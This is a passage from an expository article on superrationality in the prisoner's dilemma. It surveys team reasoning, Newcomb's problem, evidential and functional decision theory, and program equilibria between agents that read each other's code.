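When both players choose the same action, the best outcome is for both to play b, which pays 1 each. But both would get 2 if Row played b and Column played a. Players with common behaviour reach this outcome because their positions differ. Tohmé and Viglizzo respond by restricting superrationality to symmetric games.

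Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium extends superrational reasoning to asymmetric games. Fourny finds it by repeatedly eliminating joint moves that give a player less than their guarantee. In a symmetric game where this equilibrium exists, it is also the Hofstadter equilibrium. Since it is unique, swapping the players must leave it unchanged, so they all make the same move. Since no joint move Pareto-dominates it, it must also be the best outcome in which they all do so. Some symmetric games, such as Chicken, have a Hofstadter equilibrium but no perfectly transparent one.

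### What superrational players believe

Defining the best common move does not explain why anyone would make it, so Tohmé and Viglizzo model the players' beliefs. In their model, a player's type describes everything that player believes about the others' moves and types. A player of superrational type is certain that all the others share this type and will make the same superrationally justifiable move. Such a type exists in every symmetric game, because a sufficiently large space of types contains every possible combination of beliefs.

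These beliefs do not make cooperation the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a player of superrational type makes the move that player expects the others to make. If all players are of superrational type and follow this rule, and only one move is superrationally justifiable, they all make that move.

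This theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it separates two assumptions that the informal arguments combine. The first is certainty that the other player thinks alike. The second is that only outcomes in which both players do the same thing are considered, and common behaviour includes this in how it calculates payoffs. Tohmé and Viglizzo compare their conditions with those that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave for a Nash equilibrium. Those conditions also require players to know what the others will do, but each player then makes the best reply instead of a matching move.

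Players can also be certain that they are alike and still both defect. In another example from the same paper, each player correctly expects the other to defect and to hold corresponding beliefs. These players resemble two copies of a program that always defects.

### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass's translucent players each compare the expected result of their move with what they believe would happen if they switched, rather than following a matching rule. They may expect the others to react to the switch in any way. Each possible state of the world in the model fixes everyone's moves and beliefs. For every state and every alternative move by a player, a function picks out the closest state in which the player makes that move.

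In the closest state where a player makes a different move, the others' moves and beliefs stay as they were in the original state under independent behaviour, whereas under common behaviour in a symmetric game everybody makes the new move.

Game theorists had long considered players who can respond to one another's strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern discussed a player who finds out what the other will do. Nigel Howard later studied strategies that take the other player's strategy as input, strategies that respond to those, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass avoid this hierarchy because their players need only beliefs about how others would react, not a complete plan for reacting themselves.

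Since a player may expect any reaction, only a minimax dominated move, whose best payoff is lower than the worst payoff from some alternative, is certain to be a mistake. Fourny gives an example with three moves:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 9, 9 | 8, 6 | 5, 1 |
| **Row plays b** | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 4, 2 |
| **Row plays c** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

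Row can get at most 3 from c but at least 5 from a, so Row rejects c, and Column does the same. Once c is gone, b yields at most 7 and a yields at least 8, so both reject b as well. They both play a, which is also the Hofstadter equilibrium, and get 9 each.

This process can take many rounds. In a game that Halpern and Pass describe, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so 1 is eliminated. Naming 2 then yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5, so 2 is eliminated next. After k−1 rounds, only k is left.

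Fourny proves that a Hofstadter equilibrium always survives these eliminations. Let m be the move that everyone makes in the equilibrium, and let m′ be any other move. Then

best payoff from m ≥ v(m) ≥ v(m′) ≥ worst payoff from m′.

The first and last inequalities hold because v(m) is one of the payoffs that m can yield, and v(m′) is one that m′ can yield. The middle one holds by the definition of a Hofstadter equilibrium. So m′ cannot minimax dominate m. Removing dominated moves for all players at once leaves a smaller symmetric game in which m is still the best common move, so the same argument applies in every round. Each player also gets at least their guarantee, since v(m) is at least as high as the worst payoff from any move.

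The converse is false. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four joint moves survive. Requiring that each player get at least their guarantee rules out the two where one player exploits the other, but not mutual defection. According to Halpern and Pass, the joint moves that pass both tests are the equilibria of translucent players. Their theory therefore allows superrational players to cooperate but gives other players no reason to.

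The beliefs that support cooperation in this theory also differ from the assumption of common behaviour. Row must believe that Column would still be rational if Row switched. Suppose Row thinks Column would respond to defection by defecting. Defecting is then rational for Column only if Column expects to lose by switching back to cooperation, for instance because Row would go on defecting. If common behaviour held in this imagined case too, Column could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by switching, so defecting would be irrational. Under common behaviour, then, a player who imagines everyone defecting is imagining everyone using an irrational procedure.

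### Dependency equilibria

In 2003, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn described links between players' moves in terms of probabilities, an approach that Halpern and Pass suggest may be the closest to their own. Each player estimates the other's behaviour separately for each move they could make themselves. In what Spohn called a dependency equilibrium, every move that a player might make has an expected payoff at least as high as any alternative, given these estimates. If the players' moves are independent, the estimates do not vary with the player's own move, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

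Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that their moves match with probability 5/7. A player who cooperates expects 3 × 5/7, or about 2.14, and a player who defects expects the same amount, 1 × 5/7 + 5 × 2/7. Since neither move is better, this is a dependency equilibrium in which both players sometimes defect.

Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium if each player thinks that their own defection, however unlikely, would almost certainly coincide with the other's. Mutual defection is one too, because it is a Nash equilibrium. The definition allows many degrees of dependence between the players' choices, while common behaviour and superrationality both require the choices to match perfectly, which leaves only one answer to the dilemma.

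### Team reasoning

Players can also arrive at the best joint move without assuming any link between their choices. In team reasoning, a player asks "What do we want?" and then what they should do to help achieve it, instead of asking what they want for themselves. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) compares Michael Bacharach's and Robert Sugden's theories of team reasoning.

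Their main example is Hi-Lo, which has the same payoffs as Fourny's game about choosing a meal: 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low and 0 otherwise. As in the best plan game, ordinary reasoning gives Row a reason to choose high only if Row expects Column to do so. Caring about each other does not help, because the players' payoffs are equal in every cell and any weighted average of them leaves the table unchanged. A team reasoner observes that the pair does best if both choose high, and chooses high as their part of that plan.

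In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is best for a team that wants the highest total payoff. It totals 6, compared with 5 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. Gold and Colman argue that altruism alone would not be enough here either, because giving equal weight to both players' payoffs turns the dilemma into Hi-Lo. But altruists have a coordination problem only if mutual defection has a higher total than exploitation. With the payoffs above, a player who values the average of both players' payoffs gets 3 from cooperating if the other player cooperates and 2.5 if the other defects, compared with 2.5 and 1 from defecting, so cooperation is dominant.

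Team reasoners do not need to follow identical procedures. In the best plan game, Row can play a as part of the best plan for the pair as long as Row can rely on Column to play c, however Column decides. Row also does not have to believe that Column would change if Row did. In the dilemma, Row can accept that Column would still cooperate if Row defected. Defecting would raise Row's payoff from 3 to 5, but a team reasoner rejects it because the total would fall from 6 to 5.

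Team reasoning keeps some of the difficulties of assuming common behaviour. In the corridor game, two plans are equally good for the pair, and a team reasoner cannot tell which part to play. The team also needs an objective, and Bacharach and Sugden differ on what it should be. For Bacharach, someone who identifies with the group does what is best for it, allowing for the chance that the other player does not. If the objective is the highest total payoff, such a person cooperates in the dilemma even when the other player is certain to defect. The cooperator then gets nothing, but the pair's total is 5, compared with 2 if both defect.

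Sugden's players reason as a team only if they have reason to believe the others will too, and if everyone gets more than they could secure alone. In the lopsided dilemma where Row gets 10 by exploiting Column, a team that wants the highest total would have Row exploit Column, as it would under Ginsberg's global rationality. Sugden's second condition excludes this, because Column gets 0 and could have secured 1 by defecting. In his later work, Sugden also allows conventions that benefit everyone without being the best available, so choosing low can be a solution to Hi-Lo.

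Gold and Colman consider it irrational to treat one's own choice as evidence of the other player's, because this confuses correlation with causation. They defend team reasoning as ordinary rationality applied to a group, but only for players who already identify with that group. Bacharach regarded this identification as a psychological process. Sugden regarded it as a choice that one cannot judge by how well it serves a goal, since the goal depends on whether an individual or a group is acting. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires group identification, and suggest looking for a moral justification instead. Team reasoning thus does not need to justify the assumption that others would switch too, but a self-interested player still needs a reason to ask what "we" should do.

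## Does reasoning alike give a reason to cooperate?

The main objection to arguments from likeness is that they treat a prediction as a reason for acting. Even if Row is certain that both players will make the same move, it does not follow that if Row made a different move, Column would make it too. In Hofstadter's example, two children who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. But if one slipped and wrote 40, the other would still write 39.

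In the prisoner's dilemma, even if Row is certain that both players will make the same move, Row does better by defecting, as long as Column's move does not depend on Row's. The comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is relevant only if Column would also switch if Row did.

### A conclusion mistaken for an assumption

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, agree that the outcome of the dilemma will be symmetric, because both players have the same dominant move and so both will defect. But this symmetry is a conclusion about what rational players do. To test whether defection is rational, we have to ask what Row would get by cooperating, which departs from the behaviour the analysis predicts. A player who considers such a departure "cannot expect that assumptions made about his own behavior will continue to hold".

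The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the inference that Dekel and Gul reject. Its players know that they cannot make different moves, so they see a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whose 1994 rebuttal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, calls this kind of argument the fallacy of the twins. Rational players do make the same move, but Row cannot use this fact to cross out two cells of the table before working out which move is rational. If the players really were unable to differ, they would face a single decision with two options, worth 3 and 1, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

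Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes another argument of Binmore's, from 2011, about what payoffs mean. Many economists infer payoffs from choices. On this view, giving Row 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating just means that Row would defect if Row knew that Column was going to cooperate. If Row would not, the table is wrong. This settles what Row does after learning Column's move, but not, by itself, what Row does before learning it, when Row's own choice may be evidence about Column's. That requires a further assumption that if Row would choose the same move on learning either of Column's moves, it is also the right move when Row does not know Column's.

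Dekel and Gul find the same mistake in Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's puzzle about a forgetful driver. The driver faces two junctions that look identical and, at each one, cannot remember whether it is the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who goes straight on with probability p at each junction has an expected payoff of 4p(1−p) + p². The best plan is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

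The driver then arrives at a junction. Under this plan, the probability that it is the first one is 3/5, because the driver always reaches the first and reaches the second two thirds of the time. If the driver now assumes that any new value of p will apply at both junctions, the best value is 1/3, so the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan that was the best available. Dekel and Gul reply that the driver should treat behaviour at the other junction as fixed at 2/3. Going straight on and turning off are then both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change.

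The driver's plan therefore passes two tests, as happens in common-payoff games. No other common value of p is better when chosen in advance, and once on the road, the driver can't do better by changing p at one junction alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation passes the first test but fails the second, so it matters which test a player should use.

### What common knowledge of rationality adds

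Reiner examined Davis's argument from symmetry in terms of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge of rationality, as game theorists usually define it, leads players in the dilemma to defect.

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed in 1984 that players with common knowledge of rationality choose moves that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first round of removal eliminates cooperation. Each player's own rationality is enough to rule it out, so neither needs to know that the other is rational.

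The reason lies in the definition of rationality. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, set out the standard model, which Robert Aumann published in 1987. Each possible state of the world fixes what everybody does. A player is rational if no other move would have a higher expected payoff, and to calculate this one replaces that player's move in each state and leaves the others' moves as they are. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability c, switching from cooperation to defection gains 2 with probability c and 1 otherwise. The expected gain is

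2c + (1−c) = 1 + c,

which is positive whatever Row believes. In this model, a rational Row therefore never cooperates. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, so is the fact that both will defect. They can be completely certain that they will choose alike, and the certainty does them no good.

Cubitt and Sugden criticise Aumann's model for describing what players know but not how they work it out. In Cubitt and Sugden's own model, players share a way of reasoning, called common reason, which they use to derive the moves that a given standard of rational choice permits. Common reason does not supply the standard, so players can share every step of their reasoning and still defect if their shared standard holds the other player's move fixed. If they instead judged moves by assuming common behaviour, common knowledge of that standard would lead them to cooperate.

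### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The same disagreement arises in a puzzle with only one player. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A person may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both brings $1,000 more. But people who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while people who take both usually get $1,000.

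Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma consists of two such problems, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, each player may take $1,000 or decline it, and each gets a million if the other declines:

| | Column declines | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row declines** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Row takes** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

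Row gets the million if Column declines the thousand, whereas Newcomb's chooser gets it if the predictor expected the chooser to decline the thousand. Lewis removes this one difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, if some process produces a result that could support one. A good way to predict what people will do is to put replicas of them in the same situation and watch. A replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

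With these payoffs, it hardly matters if Column is a poor replica of Row. Let r be the value of the thousand as a fraction of the value of the million, here 0.001. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence should decline the thousand if the replica's average reliability is above (1+r)/2, or 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

Lewis thought that both prisoners should take the thousand even if they are certain to decide alike, because whether Row gets the million does not depend on what Row does. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he describes his opponents as convinced by conditionals such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Dekel and Gul agree with Lewis and would take both boxes. They expect that a good predictor would have left the opaque box empty, so if they surprised the predictor by taking only the opaque box, they would find nothing in it.

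If Lewis is right, nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy about an uncanny predictor, because prisoner's dilemmas are common. But several philosophers have doubted that the two problems are the same. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reviews the main objections and defends Lewis.

Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985 that Row can be nearly certain of matching Column even if the certainty doesn't come from any similarity between them. Suppose Row is 98 per cent sure of cooperating and, on separate grounds, 98 per cent sure that Column will. Row expects them to match about 96 per cent of the time. But if Row defected, Column would still very probably cooperate. Row's choice is therefore no evidence about Column's, and the game is not a Newcomb problem. Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, whose argument concerns players who are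 alike in how they reason, not just in what they will probably do. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) adds that, likewise, only some Newcomb problems are prisoners' dilemmas, because the predictor must have the right preferences over the outcomes.

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that a player cannot be in a Newcomb problem and a prisoner's dilemma at once. In his view, Row must be confident that Column is a good replica to be in a Newcomb problem. But then Row can't take seriously the two cells where the players differ, and someone who considers only two of the four cells possible does not believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required much confidence. At a reliability of 0.51, the players differ almost half the time, so Row has good reason to consider all four cells. Céspedes (2013) also rejects Bermúdez's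 argument, in *There are replicas and replicas*. Bermúdez's objection is stronger against perfect copies, where it matches Binmore's point that players who cannot differ are not in a dilemma.

Bermúdez also argued that a prisoner faces another player with aims of their own, while Newcomb's chooser faces something more like a fact of nature. Badici replies that the predictor has aims too, because it prefers to predict correctly. Susan Hurley's doubt, from 1991, was about the appeal of cooperation, which Hurley attributed to the two prisoners' collective power to bring about mutual cooperation rather than to the evidence that one choice gives about the other. Newcomb's chooser has no partner to share such a power with, although people may imagine one when they take a single box. Hurley's explanation is close to team reasoning.

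### What a player holds fixed

All of these disputes depend on what changes when Row considers a different move. Bonanno starts from a weak definition of rationality, under which a choice is rational if it is best given the person's preferences and beliefs. In 2011, followers of a radio preacher quit their jobs because they believed the world was about to end, and by this definition they acted rationally. Row also acts rationally by cooperating in the belief that Column will make whichever move Row makes. A critic of Row's choice therefore has to find fault with the belief.

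Game theorists can represent it with the closest-state functions that Halpern and Pass used for translucent players. What Row expects from a different move depends on whether Column's move stays fixed in the closest state, as under independent behaviour, or changes with Row's, as under common behaviour. The table shows Row's payoffs:

| What both players actually do | What Row considers | Payoff if Column's move stays the same | Payoff if the moves stay matched |
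|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (Row gets 3)** | Defecting | 5 | 1 |
| **Defect (Row gets 1)** | Cooperating | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns have the same players, payoffs and actual moves. Oliver Board proved in 2006 that judging moves by a function of this kind agrees with Aumann's definition of rationality exactly when players believe in independence. If Row does not believe in independence, Row can rationally cooperate.

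Logic does not determine which state is closest. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because he holds fixed that his friends are sensible and afraid of heights, and concludes that the bridge must be on fire. The father holds fixed that the bridge is safe. Similarly, to imagine defecting, Row can either hold Column's move fixed and let the two moves differ, or keep the moves matched and let Column's move change.

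Row's beliefs about causes also matter, even if they are false. If Column is a computer that copies Row's move, Row would earn more by cooperating. But if Row doesn't know this and expects Column to defect regardless, Row can rationally defect. Halpern (2014), in joint work with Valerio Capraro, considers a player who thinks that the other may sense their guilt if they decide to defect. Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, except that if Row plans to defect, Column will notice with probability s and defect too. Row gets 3 by cooperating and expects 5 − 4s by defecting, so cooperation is better if s is above 1/2. Lewis could accept this calculation, because in it Row's decision affects Column's.

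Defenders of independence regard it as part of the game when there is no leak. The philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker held that a payoff table for simultaneous moves implies that neither player's choice influences the other's. Bonanno doubts that rationality requires this assumption, since beliefs like Row's may be far-fetched without being irrational.

Another dispute is over whether Row has a move to depart from. Dekel and Gul describe cooperation as a deviation from what Row will actually do, but several philosophers and economists have argued that people who are still deciding cannot already know what they will decide. Keith DeRose argues that such people deliberate with ordinary conditionals about the future, such as "if I leave at four, I will miss the traffic". An undecided Row can say "if I cooperate, Column will too" without imagining a departure from anything. But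 a causal reasoner can reply that Column's move is as independent of Row's before Row decides as it is afterwards.

### Evidence, common causes and shared procedures

The most direct reply to the objection comes from evidential decision theory, on which Row should prefer the act that would be the best news, whether or not it causes the good outcome. If people who cooperate mostly meet cooperators, Row should cooperate. Leslie (1991) goes further, imagining a universe with two matching halves in which a person's double does whatever that person does. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone in this one. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it ensures an outcome as well as causing does. A causal reasoner would say that the double throws the stone for reasons of its own and would have thrown it anyway.

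A second reply is that two moves can have a common cause. Aumann allowed one player to believe that two others will act alike because they attended the same business school, even if neither influences the other. Bonanno asks why Row may not believe the same about Row and Column. Spohn gives a reply of this kind in *Dependency Equilibria*, where players include their own decisions in their picture of what causes what and see the two choices as jointly caused. This lets Spohn defend both cooperation and taking one box in Newcomb's problem without supposing that either choice influences the other. The difficulty is that Row has to choose a move, not just predict it as an onlooker would. If the common cause lies in the past, as shared schooling does, Row's choosing differently now will not change its effect on Column.

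Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, bases the reason to cooperate on a shared decision procedure. An agent chooses the output of its procedure that would have the best results, given that the same procedure produces the same output wherever it runs. If Row and Column run the same procedure, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so Row cooperates. If they went to the same school but use unrelated procedures, each player's choice is still evidence about the other's, but the theory gives Row no reason to cooperate.

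The two children show how this differs from the causal view. The objection is about a case where one child slips and writes 40, while functional decision theory is about a case where the division itself comes out as 40, so both children write it. Similarly, Dekel and Gul hold that a Row who defects against the prediction has departed from the shared reasoning, while for Yudkowsky and Soares, a Row who considers defecting imagines that the shared reasoning led to defection.

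If a procedure does not randomise and returns "cooperate" in this game, it could not have returned "defect", just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 and could not have been 40. Yudkowsky and Soares had no complete theory of what else would be true if it had. They also needed a way to decide when two different programs count as running the same procedure.

The Stanford framework avoids the first problem because it compares two different procedures, D and D′, and stipulates that everybody uses whichever one Row is considering. Row never has to suppose that a procedure returns something other than its actual output. But comparing procedures isn't enough to justify cooperation, since case analysis also compares them and rejects the one that cooperates. The case for cooperation therefore depends on the stipulation, which is true for someone who writes one program and installs it in every machine, but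 not obviously true for a player who already has a procedure and wonders what to do.

### How alike is alike enough?

For an evidential reasoner, the link between the players can be weak. Let x be the probability that Column cooperates if Row does, and y the probability that Column defects if Row does. Row expects 3x by cooperating and y + 5(1−y) = 5 − 4y by defecting, so cooperation is better when

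3x + 4y > 5.

If x and y are equal, this reduces to the threshold for Andrea and Bryan, 5/7 or about 71 per cent.

The probability that Column matches Row's defection (y) matters more than the probability that Column matches Row's cooperation (x), because Column's cooperation is worth 4 to a defector (5 instead of 1) but only 3 to a cooperator (3 instead of 0). If x is 0.9 and y is 0.5, the left side is 4.7 and Row should defect. If x is 0.5 and y is 0.9, it is 5.1 and Row should cooperate, although the average is 0.7 both times. In Lewis's version, the other player's refusal is worth a million whether or not the first player also refuses, so only the average matters.

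The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. Badici gives a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box may contain $1,100 and the transparent one still contains $1,000. The predictor must then be more than about 95 per cent reliable, because a person who takes only the opaque box gives up $1,000 in the hope of getting $1,100.

Row has to estimate the chance of a match separately for cooperating (x) and for defecting (y), not just how often the players will match overall. In an example like Sobel's, the moves match about 96 per cent of the time, but x is 0.98 and y is only 0.02. Row expects 2.94 from cooperating and 4.92 from defecting, so even an evidential reasoner defects.

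Self-knowledge can weaken the evidence that Row's move gives about Column's in the same way. Suppose the players know they are of the same type but not which type. One type cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and both types are equally common. If Row cooperates, Row is probably of the cooperative type, and so is Column. Whichever move Row makes, the probability that Column makes the same one is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so Row should cooperate. If the types instead cooperate 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the probability of a match falls to 0.68, and Row should defect. Suppose, however, that Row already knows both players are of the 90 per cent type. Row's choice then reveals nothing more about Column, who will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever Row does. Row expects 2.7 by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting, so Row should defect.

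A different calculation applies when Row is unsure whether Column uses the same procedure. Suppose Column shares Row's procedure with probability q, and otherwise cooperates with probability c whatever Row does. Row's expected payoffs are

- 3q + 3c(1−q) from cooperating, and
- q + (1+4c)(1−q) from defecting.

Cooperation gains 2 if the procedure is shared and loses 1 + c on average if it is not. It is therefore better when 2q > (1+c)(1−q), which gives

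q > (1+c)/(3+c).

If strangers always defect, q has to exceed 1/3. If half of them cooperate, it has to exceed 3/7, and if they all cooperate, 1/2. The threshold rises because Row gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The result for half cooperating agrees with the earlier threshold, since when q is 3/7 the moves match with probability 3/7 + (4/7)(1/2) = 5/7.

Functional decision theory can use this formula too, since it needs only uncertainty about whether the procedure is shared. A causal reasoner rejects the formula even when q is 1, because if Row's choice has no effect on Column, Row gains at least 1 by defecting.

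### Evidential equilibrium

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2012) build this kind of reasoning into a theory of games in *Evidential Equilibria in Static Games*. Each player has a social projection function, which gives the player's beliefs about the others' moves for each move the player might make. In the dilemma, x and y describe such a function. In an evidential equilibrium, every player makes the best move according to their own function. The equilibrium is consistent if the players' beliefs about the others' moves are also correct. For causal reasoners, whose beliefs about others do not vary with their own moves, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

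If x and y are both 0.8 for both players, each expects 2.4 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting. Both therefore cooperate, which is an evidential equilibrium but not a consistent one, because each thought there was a one-in-five chance that the other would defect. Mutual cooperation is consistent only if x is 1. The condition 3x + 4y > 5 then reduces to y > 1/2, the same threshold as for a player who fears that their guilt will show. Since neither player ever defects, the game never tests whether y is right.

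Mutual defection can be consistent too. Each player then correctly expects the other to defect, so y is 1, and cooperation is no better as long as x is at most 1/3. The definition leaves open which projection functions are reasonable, and so how much a player should infer about others from their own choice. Evidential and causal reasoners disagree about this.

A player can also be wrong to expect the other to reason alike. Suppose Row is certain that Column will match whichever move Row makes, but Column is a causal reasoner. Row cooperates, expecting 3, but Column defects and Row gets 0. Both have made the best move given their beliefs, so this is an evidential equilibrium, but not a consistent one. Dhami and al-Nowaihi therefore let players treat only some others as like-minded, and allow for populations that mix evidential and causal reasoners.

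In larger groups, a weaker link between players' choices can be enough to give a reason to cooperate. In one of their examples, six people each have $20 and decide how much to put into a common fund. Each of the six receives 40 cents for every dollar in the fund. If everybody gives everything, each ends up with $48. Someone who gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with $60, and if nobody gives, each keeps $20. A causal reasoner gives nothing, because a dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the giver. Suppose instead that someone treats each extra dollar they give as a sign that each of the other five will give k dollars more. They then expect to receive 0.4(1 + 5k) dollars for every dollar they give, which is more than a dollar if k is above 0.3.

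Dhami and al-Nowaihi credit Lewis with using evidential reasoning to explain why people cooperate in the dilemma, although Lewis thought it rational to defect. They offer it as a description of how people think, and in one place call it "not a strictly correct method of reasoning". It can explain cooperation only if people believe strongly enough that the other player will choose as they do. Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that cooperators in experiments put the chance that the other player will cooperate at 0.6 to 0.7, and that defectors are about as confident that the other will defect. In their own example of the dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if these two probabilities average more than 0.75. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, beliefs of 0.7 are also slightly too low. People with such beliefs who cared only about their own expected payoff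 would defect, even if they treated their own choice as evidence.

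## Would self-interested designers build agents this way?

In his May 1985 report, Ginsberg proposed that designers build the common-behaviour assumption into intelligent agents. The assumption holds if one designer installs the same program in every machine, but rival designers each have to decide whether such an agent is worth sending.

Suppose two designers each send an agent to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and the agents know nothing about each other. A designer can send an agent that assumes common behaviour, and therefore cooperates in this game, or one that always defects. Each designer gets the payoff of their own agent:

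| | Rival sends a common-behaviour agent | Rival sends a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Send a common-behaviour agent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Send a defector** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The designers are now in a prisoner's dilemma themselves, and each does better by sending a defector.

The shared procedure is still Pareto-optimal, in line with Ginsberg's Theorem 6.3. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because either designer can get 5 instead of 3 by replacing only one agent.

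The designers could avoid this problem by applying the common-behaviour assumption to themselves, but each would need a reason to believe that the rival would switch agents too. A designer without such a reason can still build an agent that checks whether the other agent is similar and cooperates only if it is.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In a program game, each designer submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither designer can gain by switching programs alone. The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, and J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz described it later. Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium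 in 2004.

Here is how this copy-checker does against itself and two simpler programs:

| | Copy-checker | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checker** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both designers submit the copy-checker, each gets 3. A designer who submits any other program instead gets at most 1, because the rival's copy-checker defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Copy-checkers also do well when they are rare. If a share s of all agents are copy-checkers and the rest always defect, a copy-checker averages 3s + (1−s) = 1 + 2s, while a defector gets 1.

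A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning. When one designer considers a change, the rival's program stays the same, as independent behaviour requires, but its move depends on the text it reads. The Stanford group's procedures took only the game and the player's position as input, so they could not respond in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that taking the designers' point of view avoids the philosophical dispute about what an agent should do when it faces its own copy, since the designers face an ordinary strategic choice.

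The method works only if the program that runs is the one the rival has read. A designer who could swap programs after the inspection would show the rival a program that cooperates with copies of itself, then run one that defects.

Copy-checking is also brittle. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, if two groups write slightly different versions of the copy-checker, they defect against each other. Even an extra space causes this. The designers therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, whereas the Stanford group wanted agents to cooperate without communicating.

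Program games also have many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the most a player can secure when the others do all they can to keep it low. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1.

Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose each program defects unless the other's text exactly matches a specified text. When both match, Row's program always cooperates and Column's cooperates 40 per cent of the time, so Row gets 1.2 on average and Column gets 4.2. Row has no reason to submit a different program, because Column's would then defect and Row would get at most 1.

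Designers can get a bad outcome even when their programs are exact copies. In the game of chicken, where a crash gives each driver −10, suppose both programs go straight with probability 0.3 against an exact copy and always go straight against any other program. The drivers crash 9 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.9. A designer who submits a different program can get at most −1, by swerving, so it is an equilibrium for both designers to submit this program. Under common behaviour the program would be irrational, because both drivers would get 0 if they shared a program that always swerves.

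### Programs that look for proofs

A more robust program examines what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues in 2014, and Andrew Critch and colleagues later, studied programs that cooperate if they find a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defect. If the proof system proves only true statements, such a program never cooperates with one that defects against it, so no rival can get more than 3.

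A match between two copies of the program looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) resolves this with a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. Here, S is the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.

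1. If there is a proof of S within the length limit, the program's search finds it.
2. The program cooperates when its search succeeds, so S is then true.
3. The proof system can establish steps 1 and 2 from the program's text.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

This requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and a limit high enough for the proof to fit.

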